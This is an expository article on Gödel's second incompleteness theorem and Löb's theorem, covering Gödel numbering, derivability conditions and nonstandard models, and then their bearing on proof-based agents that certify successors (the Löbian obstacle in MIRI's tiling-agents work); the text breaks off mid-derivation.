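# Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and the consistency statements that self-trusting agents need

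## Theories, proofs coded as numbers, and consistency as a sentence of arithmetic

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, states that a consistent mathematical theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. It is also an obstacle in the theory of artificial agents. Suppose a program takes an action only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the action meets some criterion. If one possible action is to build a second program of the same kind, the first program cannot work through everything its successor will ever do, so it needs a general proof that the successor will act only on what it has proved and that what it proves is true. LessWrong's *tiling agents* entry, on agents that build copies or better versions of themselves, describes trust between such agents as a formal proof that the later agent's conclusions will be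 true. When both programs use the same axioms, Löb's theorem, which is closely related to Gödel's, obstructs that proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) identifies Löb's theorem as the source of the serious obstacles that earlier work on proof-based agents ran into.

Both theorems concern sentences about whole numbers. It takes some machinery to see how a claim about a program's axioms could be such a sentence, and the rest of the subject uses the same machinery.

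### Formal theories, PA and ZF

A formal theory has a language, a set of axioms in that language, and rules of inference for deriving new formulas from earlier ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds that an algorithm must be able to decide whether a given string is an axiom and whether a given step applies a rule correctly. There may be infinitely many axioms as long as they meet this test. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules, and a theorem is the last formula of a proof. Because an algorithm can check every step, checking a proof does not require understanding what it is about.

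Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard theory of the natural numbers. Its language has a symbol for zero, a stroke ′ for "the next number after", signs for addition, multiplication and equality, and the usual logical vocabulary. It names each number by a numeral: 0, 0′, 0″ and so on. Oberhoff (2024), in *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?*, lists its axioms in two parts. Seven of them make up a weak theory known as Robinson arithmetic, or Q:

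- Zero comes after no number, different numbers have different successors, and every number except zero is a successor.
- Addition obeys x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′.
- Multiplication obeys x × 0 = 0 and x × y′ = x + (x × y).

The second part is induction. For every formula P, PA has the axiom that if P holds of 0, and if P passes from each number to the next, then P holds of every number. This gives infinitely many axioms, one per formula, but checking whether a given sentence is one of them is routine. Induction makes PA much stronger than Q, which cannot even prove that x + y = y + x for all x and y.

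Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, ZF, is far stronger than PA. It describes sets, including infinite ones, and represents numbers as sets of a particular kind, so it proves a translation of everything PA proves. ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice, which allows one to pick an element from each of infinitely many sets at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ZFC is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics, and without its axiom of infinity it is proof-theoretically about as strong as PA. ZFC is consistent if and only if ZF is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel* lists, among Gödel's results of the late 1930s, a proof that the axiom of choice is consistent with ZF, so if ZF is consistent, ZFC is too. The converse holds because ZFC contains ZF.

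### From proofs to numbers

PA's formulas are about numbers, not about formulas or proofs, so Gödel used numbers to represent strings of symbols. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first receives its own number, for instance 1 for "0", 2 for the stroke and 5 for "=". The formula 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these as exponents on the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430, the *Gödel number* of the formula. Since every number above 1 factorises into primes in only one way, one can also recover the symbols from the number. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which gives the sequence 1, 2 and so the expression 0′, PA's name for the number one.

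Codes of this kind grow very quickly, and Oberhoff argues for a simpler scheme that treats each symbol as a digit, reads the whole string as a number, and reserves one extra digit for the line breaks in a proof. With a toy alphabet of ten symbols, ordinary decimal digits are enough.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | new line | 0 | ′ | + | × | = | ¬ | → | ∀ | x |

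Here is a two-line proof in PA that zero plus zero is zero. (The sign ∀ means "for all".)

| Formula | Digits | Why PA allows the line |
|---|---|---|
| ∀x x+0=x | 8993159 | an axiom for addition |
| 0+0=0 | 13151 | the line above, with 0 put for x |

Joining the two lines, with a 0 for the line break, gives the number 8,993,159,013,151 for the complete proof. A realistic alphabet needs brackets and more variables, so it needs a base larger than ten, but the method is otherwise the same.

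### The mechanical check, provability and consistency

Oberhoff gives a few lines of pseudocode for a program that checks whether a number p codes a proof of a formula φ. The program goes through the lines of p in order and rejects if any line is neither an axiom nor a consequence of earlier lines. It also rejects if the last line is not φ, and otherwise it accepts. It always halts, because p has finitely many lines. Readers in 1931 had no programming languages to make this look obvious, and Gödel spelled out his checker in a chain of 46 definitions.

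Arithmetic with addition and multiplication can describe any such computation, so there is a formula Prf_T(p, φ) that holds exactly when p codes a proof of φ from the axioms of the theory T. (Strictly, the second argument is the Gödel number of φ.) The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* states the fact that everything later depends on. For any particular p and φ, PA proves Prf_T(p, φ) if p codes a T-proof of φ, and proves its negation if not. Even Q is strong enough to do this.

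T need not be PA. A proof in ZF is also a finite string, so PA can prove that a particular number does or does not code a ZF-proof of a particular formula, even though PA has no axioms about sets. This only requires checking that each line is an axiom of ZF or follows from earlier lines, not whether the sets it describes exist.

Two more definitions complete the machinery. The first is provability:

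□_T φ is the sentence "there is a number p such that Prf_T(p, φ)".

With that one quantifier, the check is no longer mechanical. A search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually find a proof of φ if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and in general there is no way to tell that it never will. Provability is the only undecidable notion among the syntactic notions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines in its account of the coding.

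The second definition is consistency. A theory is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction, and in classical logic a theory that proves one contradiction proves every sentence whatever. It is therefore enough to watch for a single absurdity, by custom 0 = 1:

Con(T) is the sentence "for every number p, not Prf_T(p, 0 = 1)".

This is the same as the negation of □_T(0 = 1). In the toy code, 0 = 1 is the string 0=0′, with digits 1512, so Con(PA) is a claim about the digits of whole numbers, namely that no number passing the PA-check has 1512 as its last line.

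### Σ1 and Π1 sentences

□_T φ is a *Σ1 sentence*, which has the form "some number passes this mechanical check", and Con(T) is a *Π1 sentence*, which has the form "every number passes this mechanical check". More exactly, the open-ended quantifiers ("there is a number" in the Σ1 case, "for every number" in the Π1 case) all stand at the front, and any quantifier inside the check has a bound, as in "for every x below 500", so the check always finishes. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is also a Π1 sentence. The negation of a sentence in either class is equivalent to a sentence in the other.

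PA handles the two classes differently. It proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness, which Q also has. If a Σ1 sentence is true, some number n passes its check. That check is a finite computation, so PA can reproduce it line by line and then infer in one logical step that some number passes. PA also refutes every false Π1 sentence, because such a sentence has a counterexample that PA can verify.

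PA can confirm each instance of a true Π1 sentence separately, but it can't prove the whole sentence by copying a single computation, because there are infinitely many instances and a proof is finite. Induction sometimes supplies a finite argument that covers every case, which is how PA proves that the order of addition does not matter, but for some true Π1 sentences PA has no such argument. Con(PA) is the standard example. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true, but by Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove it.

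### Consistent, sound, true

Discussions of self-trust use three words that are easy to confuse. An arithmetic sentence is *true* if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2, …, which logicians call the *standard model*. A theory is *sound* if all of its arithmetic theorems are true. A theory is *consistent* if no proof in it ends in a contradiction, so consistency, unlike soundness, is defined without mentioning truth.

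A sound theory is consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. A consistent theory may be unsound, and an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the usual example. Add to PA the axiom □_PA(0 = 1), meaning "PA is inconsistent". If the new theory contained a contradiction, PA alone would refute the added axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So the new theory is consistent, but its added axiom is false. The theory proves that some number codes a contradiction in PA, yet for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on it also proves that this particular number does not. Gödel called theories without this defect *ω-consistent*, and his original proof of the first incompleteness theorem (that a theory like PA leaves some sentences undecided) assumed ω-consistency.

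Consistency does guarantee that a theory's Π1 theorems are true, provided the theory contains Q. If such a theory proved a false Π1 sentence, the sentence would have a counterexample, and the theory could verify it and so contradict itself. Σ1 theorems of a consistent theory can be false, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" shows. So when a consistent theory containing Q proves that a search will never succeed, the conclusion is true, but when it proves that a search will eventually succeed, the conclusion may be false.

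### Models with extra numbers

A consistent theory with a false axiom seems odd. By a basic theorem of logic, every consistent first-order theory has a *model*, a structure in which all its axioms hold. If PA is consistent, what structure could be a model of "PA is inconsistent"?

The answer is a *nonstandard model*, which contains the ordinary numbers and further elements that come after all of them. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, gives the usual construction, which adds to PA a new name c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any finite set of the new axioms holds in the ordinary numbers, along with PA, if c names a large enough number. The compactness theorem states that a theory has a model if every finite part of it has one, so the extended theory has a model. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number, and all the axioms of PA hold, including induction.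 Induction does not exclude the extra elements because no formula of PA picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in such a model. If one did, induction would show that every element is an ordinary number, since 0 is one and the successor of an ordinary number is also one.

PA has both standard and nonstandard models, but PA plus "PA is inconsistent" has only nonstandard ones. In each of these models, some element e satisfies the formula "e codes a PA-proof of 0 = 1". This e cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA refutes the formula for each of them. Nobody could decode e into a list of lines that ends in a contradiction, since, as Artemov puts it, e does not correspond to any real finite derivation. But e still satisfies the formula, and PA has no other definition of a proof of 0 = 1 that would exclude it.

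### Every instance without the general statement

Assume that PA is consistent. Then, however large n is, checking whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1 ends in rejection, and PA proves that n codes no such proof. In the toy code, for example, 0 is a blank line, and 1 is the lone symbol "0", which is not a formula. The number 1512 has the right last line, but that line is its only line and is not an axiom. PA also proves "No number below a billion codes a contradiction", and the same sentence with any other number as the bound, because PA (like Q) can prove that the numbers below a given bound are just those on a finite list. But PA cannot prove the sentence without a bound, "No number codes a contradiction".

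Nonstandard models show how the instances differ from the general sentence Con(PA). The instances concern 0, 1, 2 and so on, and they hold in every model of PA. Con(PA) covers everything in the model, including the extra elements, so it fails in a model that contains an element like e, even though every instance holds there. Artemov points out that adding all the instances to PA as axioms yields PA again, whereas adding Con(PA) yields a strictly stronger theory. He also argues that the instances are the faithful rendering of consistency, so that PA does prove its own consistency in the sense that matters. That is his own thesis, and it does not affect Gödel's theorem about Con(PA).

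The weaker theory Q has the same gap for a simpler fact, that addition is commutative. Q proves 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 and every other particular case, but not the general law. PA proves the general law by induction, but has gaps of its own at Con(PA) and Con(ZF). If ZF is consistent, PA proves "n is not the Gödel number of a proof of a contradiction in ZF" for each number n, but it can't prove the general statement for ZF or any other theory that contains PA's axioms. The infinite chains of theories that researchers later built for self-trusting agents use exactly this sentence about n as a condition in their axioms.

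## Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and Löb's theorem

PA is not alone in failing to prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem covers every theory T that meets three hypotheses:

- An algorithm can list the axioms of T.
- T is consistent.
- T contains enough arithmetic. All of PA is more than enough, and a translation of PA, such as ZF contains, serves equally well.

The conclusion is that T does not prove Con(T).

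The second incompleteness theorem requires a theory T to be consistent, to have axioms that an algorithm can list, and to contain enough arithmetic. An inconsistent theory proves Con(T) because it proves everything. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is consistent, contains PA and decides every arithmetic sentence, but no algorithm can list its axioms. As a result, no algorithm can check its proofs, and it has no Con(T) of the usual kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the minimum arithmetic for the standard proofs at roughly primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory between Q and PA that has induction only for formulas without quantifiers. Some theories with less arithmetic prove sentences that express their own consistency.

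Gödel stated the theorem at the end of his 1931 paper *Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia Mathematica und verwandter Systeme I*, published in *Monatshefte für Mathematik und Physik*. He only sketched the proof and promised the details in a later work, which never came out, according to Kurahashi's *A note on derivability conditions* (2019). John von Neumann had heard Gödel announce the first theorem in Königsberg in September 1930, and wrote to him on 20 November that he had found the second as a corollary. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in the second volume of *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1939), organising it around a set of conditions on the provability formula. Martin Löb simplified these conditions and used them to prove a stronger theorem in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (1955), published in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

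### The three derivability conditions

Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for □_T φ as long as only one theory is involved. The modern conditions are these:

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ | When T proves a sentence, T also proves that the sentence has a proof. |
| D2 | T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ) | T proves: if φ → ψ and φ both have proofs, so does ψ. |
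| D3 | T ⊢ □φ → □□φ | T proves: if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has a proof too. |

D1 follows from Σ1-completeness, because □φ is a Σ1 sentence and is true whenever T proves φ. In the derivations below, D1 lets us put a box in front of any line T has already proved.

D2 holds because T can describe the simple operation of joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line. D2 lets us apply modus ponens (from φ → ψ and φ, infer ψ) to sentences preceded by a box.

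D3 takes much more work to prove. A logician establishes D1 from outside T, one proved sentence at a time. For D3, the logician must formalize the same reasoning as a proof in T, without having any particular proof of φ to work from. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* puts the length of this work at about a dozen tedious pages.

Löb derived D3 from two facts that Hilbert and Bernays had established. The sentence □φ has the form "for some x, f(x) = 0", where f is a simple computable function that gives 0 exactly when x codes a proof of φ. Hilbert and Bernays had shown that if f(x) = 0, then T proves this equation with the numeral for x filled in, and that T proves this implication. They had also shown that if T ⊢ ψ → χ, then T ⊢ □ψ → □χ. T can therefore carry out the following argument. If φ has a proof, some x satisfies f(x) = 0, so the equation for that x has a proof. The equation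 implies □φ, so by the second fact □φ has a proof as well.

The first of those two facts takes most of the work, because proving it requires reasoning about coded formulas inside a formal theory. Textbooks tend to pass over this work. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021), which reports a computer-checked proof, mentions one published account with 34 highly technical definitions and seven lines of proof to justify them. The computer-checked proof uses a theory of finite sets instead of arithmetic, so that codes can be ordered pairs and there is no need to first derive the uniqueness of prime factorisation inside the formal theory.

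D1 is easy to confuse with the implication φ → □φ, which T does not prove in general. If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true but PA does not prove it, so the implication is false for φ = Con(PA). T does prove φ → □φ for every Σ1 sentence φ, and D3 is the special case where φ has the form □ψ.

The proofs need these conditions, but the conditions don't define provability. An exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* has the reader check that the formula "x codes a sentence" also satisfies all three. Kurahashi shows that they are not enough to prove every version of the second theorem either. They guarantee that T does not prove "0 = 1 has no proof in T", but not that T fails to prove the sentence Gödel used in 1931, "some formula has no proof in T". For the ordinary formula Prf_T, T proves that the two sentences are equivalent, because T can show that a proof of 0 = 1 extends to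 a proof of any formula, so the difference matters only for unusual definitions of proof.

### A sentence about its own provability

The proof of Löb's theorem needs, for any sentence φ, a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if L has a proof in T, then φ". Löb constructs L so that it contains a description of its own Gödel number, a method he credits to Gödel. L cannot contain the numeral for that number, because a sentence that contains the numeral for n has more than n symbols, so its Gödel number is larger than n.

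Let sub(k, m) be the Gödel number of the formula obtained by replacing the variable a in the formula numbered k with the numeral for m. This substitution is mechanical, so T can prove the value of sub(k, m) for any given k and m.

1. Let F be the formula "if the formula with number sub(a, a) has a proof in T, then φ". It has a Gödel number, f.
2. Replace a in F by the numeral for f, and call the result L. So L is the sentence "if the formula with number sub(f, f) has a proof in T, then φ".
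3. Compute sub(f, f). It is the number of the formula that results from taking formula number f, which is F, and replacing a by f. That formula is L.

So sub(f, f) is the Gödel number of L. T can verify this computation, so T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The same method works with any formula in place of the provability formula, and logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma or fixed-point lemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma gives only a provable equivalence between two sentences, so the popular description that L "talks about itself" is too strong.

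L is the arithmetical counterpart of a paradox in ordinary language, which Löb added to his paper at the referee's suggestion. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then its condition holds, so A is true. This shows that if B is true then A is true, which is what B states. So B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever A says. Arithmetic avoids the paradox because it has no formula for truth. If its formula for provability is used instead, every step of the argument works except the one from "φ has a proof" to φ.

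### Löb's theorem, line by line

Löb's theorem takes that missing step as its hypothesis. It states that if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ. T proves every line of the proof below.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | fixed point |
| 2 | L → (□L → φ) | half of line 1 |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | line 2, **D1** |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → φ) | line 3, **D2** |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | line 4, **D2** |
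| 6 | □L → □□L | **D3** |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the hypothesis |
| 9 | □L → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | L | line 9, other half of line 1 |
| 11 | □L | line 10, **D1** |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for every φ and show, inside T, that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. Only line 8 uses the hypothesis, to get from "φ has a proof" to φ. Line 9 is then the right-hand side of line 1, so T proves L, and the remaining lines follow immediately. Line 7 uses □L twice, once as it stands and once to obtain □□L. *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) identifies this double use of a boxed assumption as something the underlying logic must allow for Gödel's argument to work. Classical logic allows it without restriction.

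Löb's theorem is surprising because it limits when T can prove □φ → φ, an implication that anyone who trusts T will accept. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" only if it can prove Goldbach's conjecture itself. In general, T proves □φ → φ exactly when it proves φ, since a proof of φ also gives a proof of any implication with φ as its conclusion. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ, which is the obstacle for an agent that wants to certify a successor that uses the same axioms.

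PA does satisfy a weaker condition, namely that PA ⊢ φ whenever PA ⊢ □φ. Since PA is sound, any □φ it proves is true, so some ordinary number codes a proof of φ. This condition is about what PA proves, and the argument for it is made outside PA, using PA's soundness. Löb's theorem is about whether PA proves the sentence □φ → φ.

Löb's original purpose was to answer a narrower question. In 1952 Leon Henkin had asked whether T proves or leaves undecided a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, T ⊢ H ↔ □H. A consistent T cannot prove Gödel's corresponding sentence, which is equivalent to its own *un*provability, but no argument as simple settles Henkin's case. Löb's theorem settles it because the equivalence includes □H → H, so T proves H. In a footnote, Löb credits the general formulation to the referee, who was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

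T can also prove a version of the theorem about itself:

T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* also attributes this version to Löb, and the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* derives it from the ordinary version. Let S be the displayed sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves S if it proves □S → S. To prove this implication in T, assume □S and the left side of S, □(□φ → φ). D3 gives □□(□φ → φ). Applying D2 to this and □S gives □□φ. Applying D2 again, to □(□φ → φ) and □□φ, gives □φ, which is the right side of S.

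### The second theorem as a special case

Let φ be 0 = 1 and suppose that T proves Con(T), which is ¬□(0 = 1). Since T proves that □(0 = 1) is false, it also proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T then proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T), which is Gödel's second theorem. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) presents the theorem this way, as a corollary with a proof of a few lines.

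The argument is closer to Gödel's own than it looks. When φ is 0 = 1, the fixed point L is equivalent to "if L has a proof, then 0 = 1", or in other words to "L has no proof". That is the sentence G from his first incompleteness theorem, with T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Line 7 becomes □G → □(0 = 1), and turning it round gives

T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□G.

T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, which formalises half of the first theorem, "if T is consistent, T does not prove G". Gödel's sketch consisted of the observation that T can formalise this half. If T proved Con(T), it would prove ¬□G and therefore G. By D1 it would then also prove □G, so it would prove both □G and ¬□G. T also proves the converse, ¬□G → Con(T), because a theory that fails to prove some sentence is consistent. So T proves that G, Gödel's first example of an undecided sentence, is equivalent to Con(T).

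The formalised version of Löb's theorem gives a formalised second theorem in the same manner, a substitution that nLab's *Löb's theorem* carries out in modal notation. With 0 = 1 for φ it becomes □Con(T) → □(0 = 1), so

T ⊢ Con(T) → ¬□Con(T).

T proves that if it is consistent, it does not prove that it is.

### From the second theorem back to Löb's

One can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose T ⊢ □_T φ → φ and, for contradiction, that T does not prove φ. Let U be the theory T + ¬φ, which adds ¬φ to the axioms of T.

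1. U is consistent. If T and ¬φ together led to a contradiction, T alone would prove φ.
2. U proves ¬□_T φ. It has ¬φ as an axiom and it has T's theorem □_T φ → φ, and the two together give ¬□_T φ.
3. U proves Con(U). Step 1 rests on the fact that T + ¬φ is inconsistent exactly when T proves φ. This fact is elementary, a matter of rearranging proofs, and U can prove it. So from ¬□_T φ, U can infer that U is consistent.
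4. U meets the hypotheses of the second theorem, since adding one axiom to T keeps the list mechanical and the arithmetic intact. Being consistent, U cannot prove Con(U). This contradicts step 3, so T proves φ after all.

Gödel's theorem is thus the special case of Löb's in which φ is a false sentence such as 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem follows from applying Gödel's to each theory T + ¬φ. If T proves □_T φ → φ, then T also proves that if ¬φ is true, T + ¬φ is consistent. Since T + ¬φ has ¬φ as an axiom, it proves its own consistency.

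### A consistent theory that proves its own inconsistency

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA), or W for short, is the earlier example of a theory that is consistent (if PA is) but unsound. The formalised second theorem implies that PA itself proves "if PA is consistent, so is W".

W has the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Every proof in PA is also a proof in W, and W proves this, so W proves that W is inconsistent, even though it is in fact consistent. W also proves that anything can be proved from a contradiction, so it proves □_W φ for every sentence φ. In particular, it proves □_W(0 = 1). Like PA, it also proves 0 ≠ 1, so it proves the negation of □_W(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. W therefore proves that one of its theorems is false, whereas PA only fails to prove that all its theorems are true.

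For a theory that meets the other hypotheses, the possibilities are as follows.

| If T is | T proves Con(T) | T proves ¬Con(T) |
|---|---|---|
| sound | no | no |
| consistent but unsound | no | in some cases, such as W |
| inconsistent | yes | yes |

A proof of ¬Con(T) in T thus does not show that T is inconsistent. Schwarz's *Suppose ZFC proves its own inconsistency* considers what would follow if someone found a proof in ZFC that ZFC is inconsistent. Like W, ZFC might still be consistent, with no ordinary number coding a proof of 1 = 0. The discovery would show that ZFC is ω-inconsistent and has a false theorem. Showing that ZFC is inconsistent would require a proof of 1 = 0 in ZFC.

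In a model of W, the "proof of a contradiction" is the nonstandard element e described earlier. The model's elements obey all of PA's laws, including division with remainder, so e has decimal digits. In the toy code, where 0 = 1 has the digits 1512 and the digit 0 marks a new line, e leaves the remainder 1512 when divided by 100,000. Its final digits are therefore 01512, which encode a line break followed by the contradiction. We can keep reading backward one digit at a time, and each step gives an ordinary digit, but the number of digits in e is itself nonstandard, so no ordinary number of steps reaches the beginning.

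The error in e is an "axiom" that no real proof in PA could contain. PA proves the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms, a property called reflexiveness. So for each ordinary number n, PA proves that no proof of 0 = 1 uses only PA-axioms with Gödel numbers below n. (It does not follow that PA proves Con(PA), because infinitely many separate theorems need not add up to a general one.) These theorems all hold in the model, so the largest Gödel number of any axiom in e exceeds every ordinary number. PA has only finitely many axioms besides induction, so the axiom with this Gödel number must be an "induction axiom" for a "formula" with more symbols than any ordinary number. It passes PA's test for being an axiom, as the test applies in the model, but no finite string of symbols corresponds to it.

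### Reasons to believe that a theory is consistent

The second theorem does not make the consistency of PA doubtful. It concerns what particular axioms can prove, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, it leaves open whether a conclusive argument for consistency exists outside them. Such arguments exist for many theories. ZF proves Con(PA) because the natural numbers form a set in ZF, ZF can show that all of PA's axioms hold in that set, and axioms that hold in some structure cannot lead to a contradiction. In the 1930s, Gerhard Gentzen found another proof that does not require a theory of infinite sets as strong as ZF. He extended induction from the natural numbers to a longer ordering called ε₀ and derived the consistency of PA from this extended principle. By the second theorem, PA cannot prove the extended principle.

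There is also a simpler reason to accept Con(PA). Anyone who believes that PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and that its rules preserve truth is committed to believing that PA never proves 0 = 1. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel concluded that nobody can consistently claim to see both that a given system of axioms is correct and that it contains all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, but their consistency does not follow from the axioms.

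A proof of Con(T) in T would be no evidence that T is consistent, since an inconsistent T proves every sentence, including Con(T). By the second theorem, such a proof would show that T is inconsistent. So the theorem does not deprive anyone of a useful way to certify T's consistency.

Hilbert had hoped to justify strong theories such as ZFC by proving them consistent in a much weaker theory of finite strings, which hardly anyone would dispute. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. ZFC proves a translation of everything that such a weaker theory proves, so if the weaker theory proved Con(ZFC), ZFC would prove it too, and then ZFC would be inconsistent. A stronger theory can still prove Con(ZFC), but this will hardly reassure a person who doubts ZFC, because that person has at least as much reason to doubt the stronger theory.

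The simplest way to strengthen T so that it proves the consistency of T is to add Con(T) as an axiom. If T is sound, so is the resulting theory, T + Con(T). But the second theorem applies to this theory too, so it does not prove Con(T + Con(T)), and adding that sentence as another axiom produces a theory with the same limitation. One can repeat this through infinitely many stages and combine all their axioms into one theory. If that theory is consistent and an algorithm can list its axioms, it does not prove its own consistency either.

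## What an agent must prove before it builds a successor

These theorems constrain an agent that acts only on proofs when one of its possible actions is to build another agent like itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this case in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In their model, a parent agent A1 considers building a successor, A0. Both have the same goal G, and each takes an action only after proving that the action achieves G.

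The rule makes sense only if G is a sentence in the language of the agents' axioms. The simplest assumption is that the world is a computation, so that a program could in principle work out the world's state at any time. A claim about what happens in the world is then a claim about numbers, like the claim that a certain program never halts.

In Yudkowsky's announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), the reason for requiring proof is that a program may rewrite itself many times, and the risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that at least one of a hundred rewrites does so is about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems always leaves some risk of this kind. If the axioms are true, everything proved from them is also true, so the risk of a false conclusion doesn't grow with the number of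 proofs.

According to the announcement, the model is also very far from a realistic AI, and first-order logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. A commenter objected that there are countless other ways to model a self-improving AI, so work on this one would probably never apply to a real system. The reply was that a first formal model is useful because people can then list exactly which properties it lacks. The rule still has advocates, including Amin, who proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that a system's modifications to itself should carry proofs, so that properties of the system could be proved even though it can change.

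### The parent's argument

Let T be A1's theory and S be A0's. Let b stand for both an action open to A0 and the sentence "A0 takes action b". A0's rule lets it take b only if it has found a proof in S of b → G. A1 can then argue as follows.

1. A0 takes an action only after its proof checker has accepted a proof that the action achieves G. So for every b, b → □_S(b → G).
2. What S proves about A0's actions is true. So for every b, □_S(b → G) → (b → G).
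3. Suppose A0 takes some action b. By step 1, S proves b → G. By step 2, b → G is true. Since b is true as well, so is G.
4. So building A0 achieves G.

A1 is bound by the same rule as A0, so this argument must be a proof in T. Step 1 is ordinary program verification, which A1 can do by reading A0's source code. Step 2 is the hard part because it infers b → G from "S proves b → G", which requires T to prove something about the truth of S's theorems.

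The argument leaves out the case in which A0 finds no proof and does nothing. The MIRI paper handles this case with a harmless default outcome. A0 must prove that an action leads to either G or the default, and A1 must also prove that A0 doing nothing leads to the default.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) build the default into the agent. One component, the suggester, is clever but not fully trusted. It proposes an action together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least that of a fixed fallback action. A second component, the verifier, checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid and the fallback otherwise. To certify a successor of the same design, the parent needs to know that its action produces that successor and that the successor's fallback policy does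 at least as well as the parent's own fallback action. These are facts about the environment that may hold in some cases and not in others. The parent also needs to know that the successor's theorems about expected utility are true, which is the same requirement as step 2.

### Why the parent cannot check each proof

A1 would not need step 2 if it knew which proof A0 would find. Suppose T contains the axioms of S, and let p be a particular number. If p codes an S-proof of b → G, then T proves b → G by the same proof. If p codes no such proof, T proves that it doesn't. Either way, T proves the sentence "if p codes an S-proof of b → G, then b → G". T proves this sentence for each p separately, but step 2 is the general statement that it holds for every p. Con(PA) is likewise a general statement whose instances PA proves one by one.

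A1 does not know the proof in advance because A0 will make its decisions later, with observations that A1 does not yet have. Even if A1 could list every possible observation, it would have to do all of A0's thinking beforehand, which would leave little reason to build a faster or more capable successor. The MIRI paper therefore requires that a parent be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do, and calls this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

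Arbital's *Vingean reflection* formalizes the principle as a rule that an agent, A1, should mention the actions of its successor, A0, only inside quantifiers. A1 may reason about "every action b that A0 takes", but not from the premise that A0 will take action 17. The article uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, so they could conclude that its moves would be aimed at winning.

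The principle rules out some easy results. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent which chooses its response to every possible observation in a single computation never strictly prefers to modify itself, if the environment rewards only the agent's behaviour and not how the agent chooses it. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

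### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose now that A0 uses the same theory as A1, so that S is T. For step 2, T must prove

for every b, □_T(b → G) → (b → G).

Löb's theorem extends to such a family of sentences in two moves. First, T proves that if "for every b, b → G" has a proof, then so does b → G for each particular b, by filling in the name of the action. By step 2, each of these sentences is then true, so T proves that if "for every b, b → G" has a proof, then for every b, b → G. Second, this conditional is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for the single sentence "for every b, b → G", so T proves that sentence.

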